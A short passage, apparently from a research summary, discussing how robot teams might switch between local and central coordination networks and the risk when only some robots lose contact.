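Xiao, Hoffman and colleagues intended the local networks for teams with little or no communication, and did not test switching between the local and central networks during a task. A team could follow the central network while the link holds and the local ones when it fails. But if only some of the robots lost contact, the rest would still be following a central plan that works as intended only if every robot receives its instructions.
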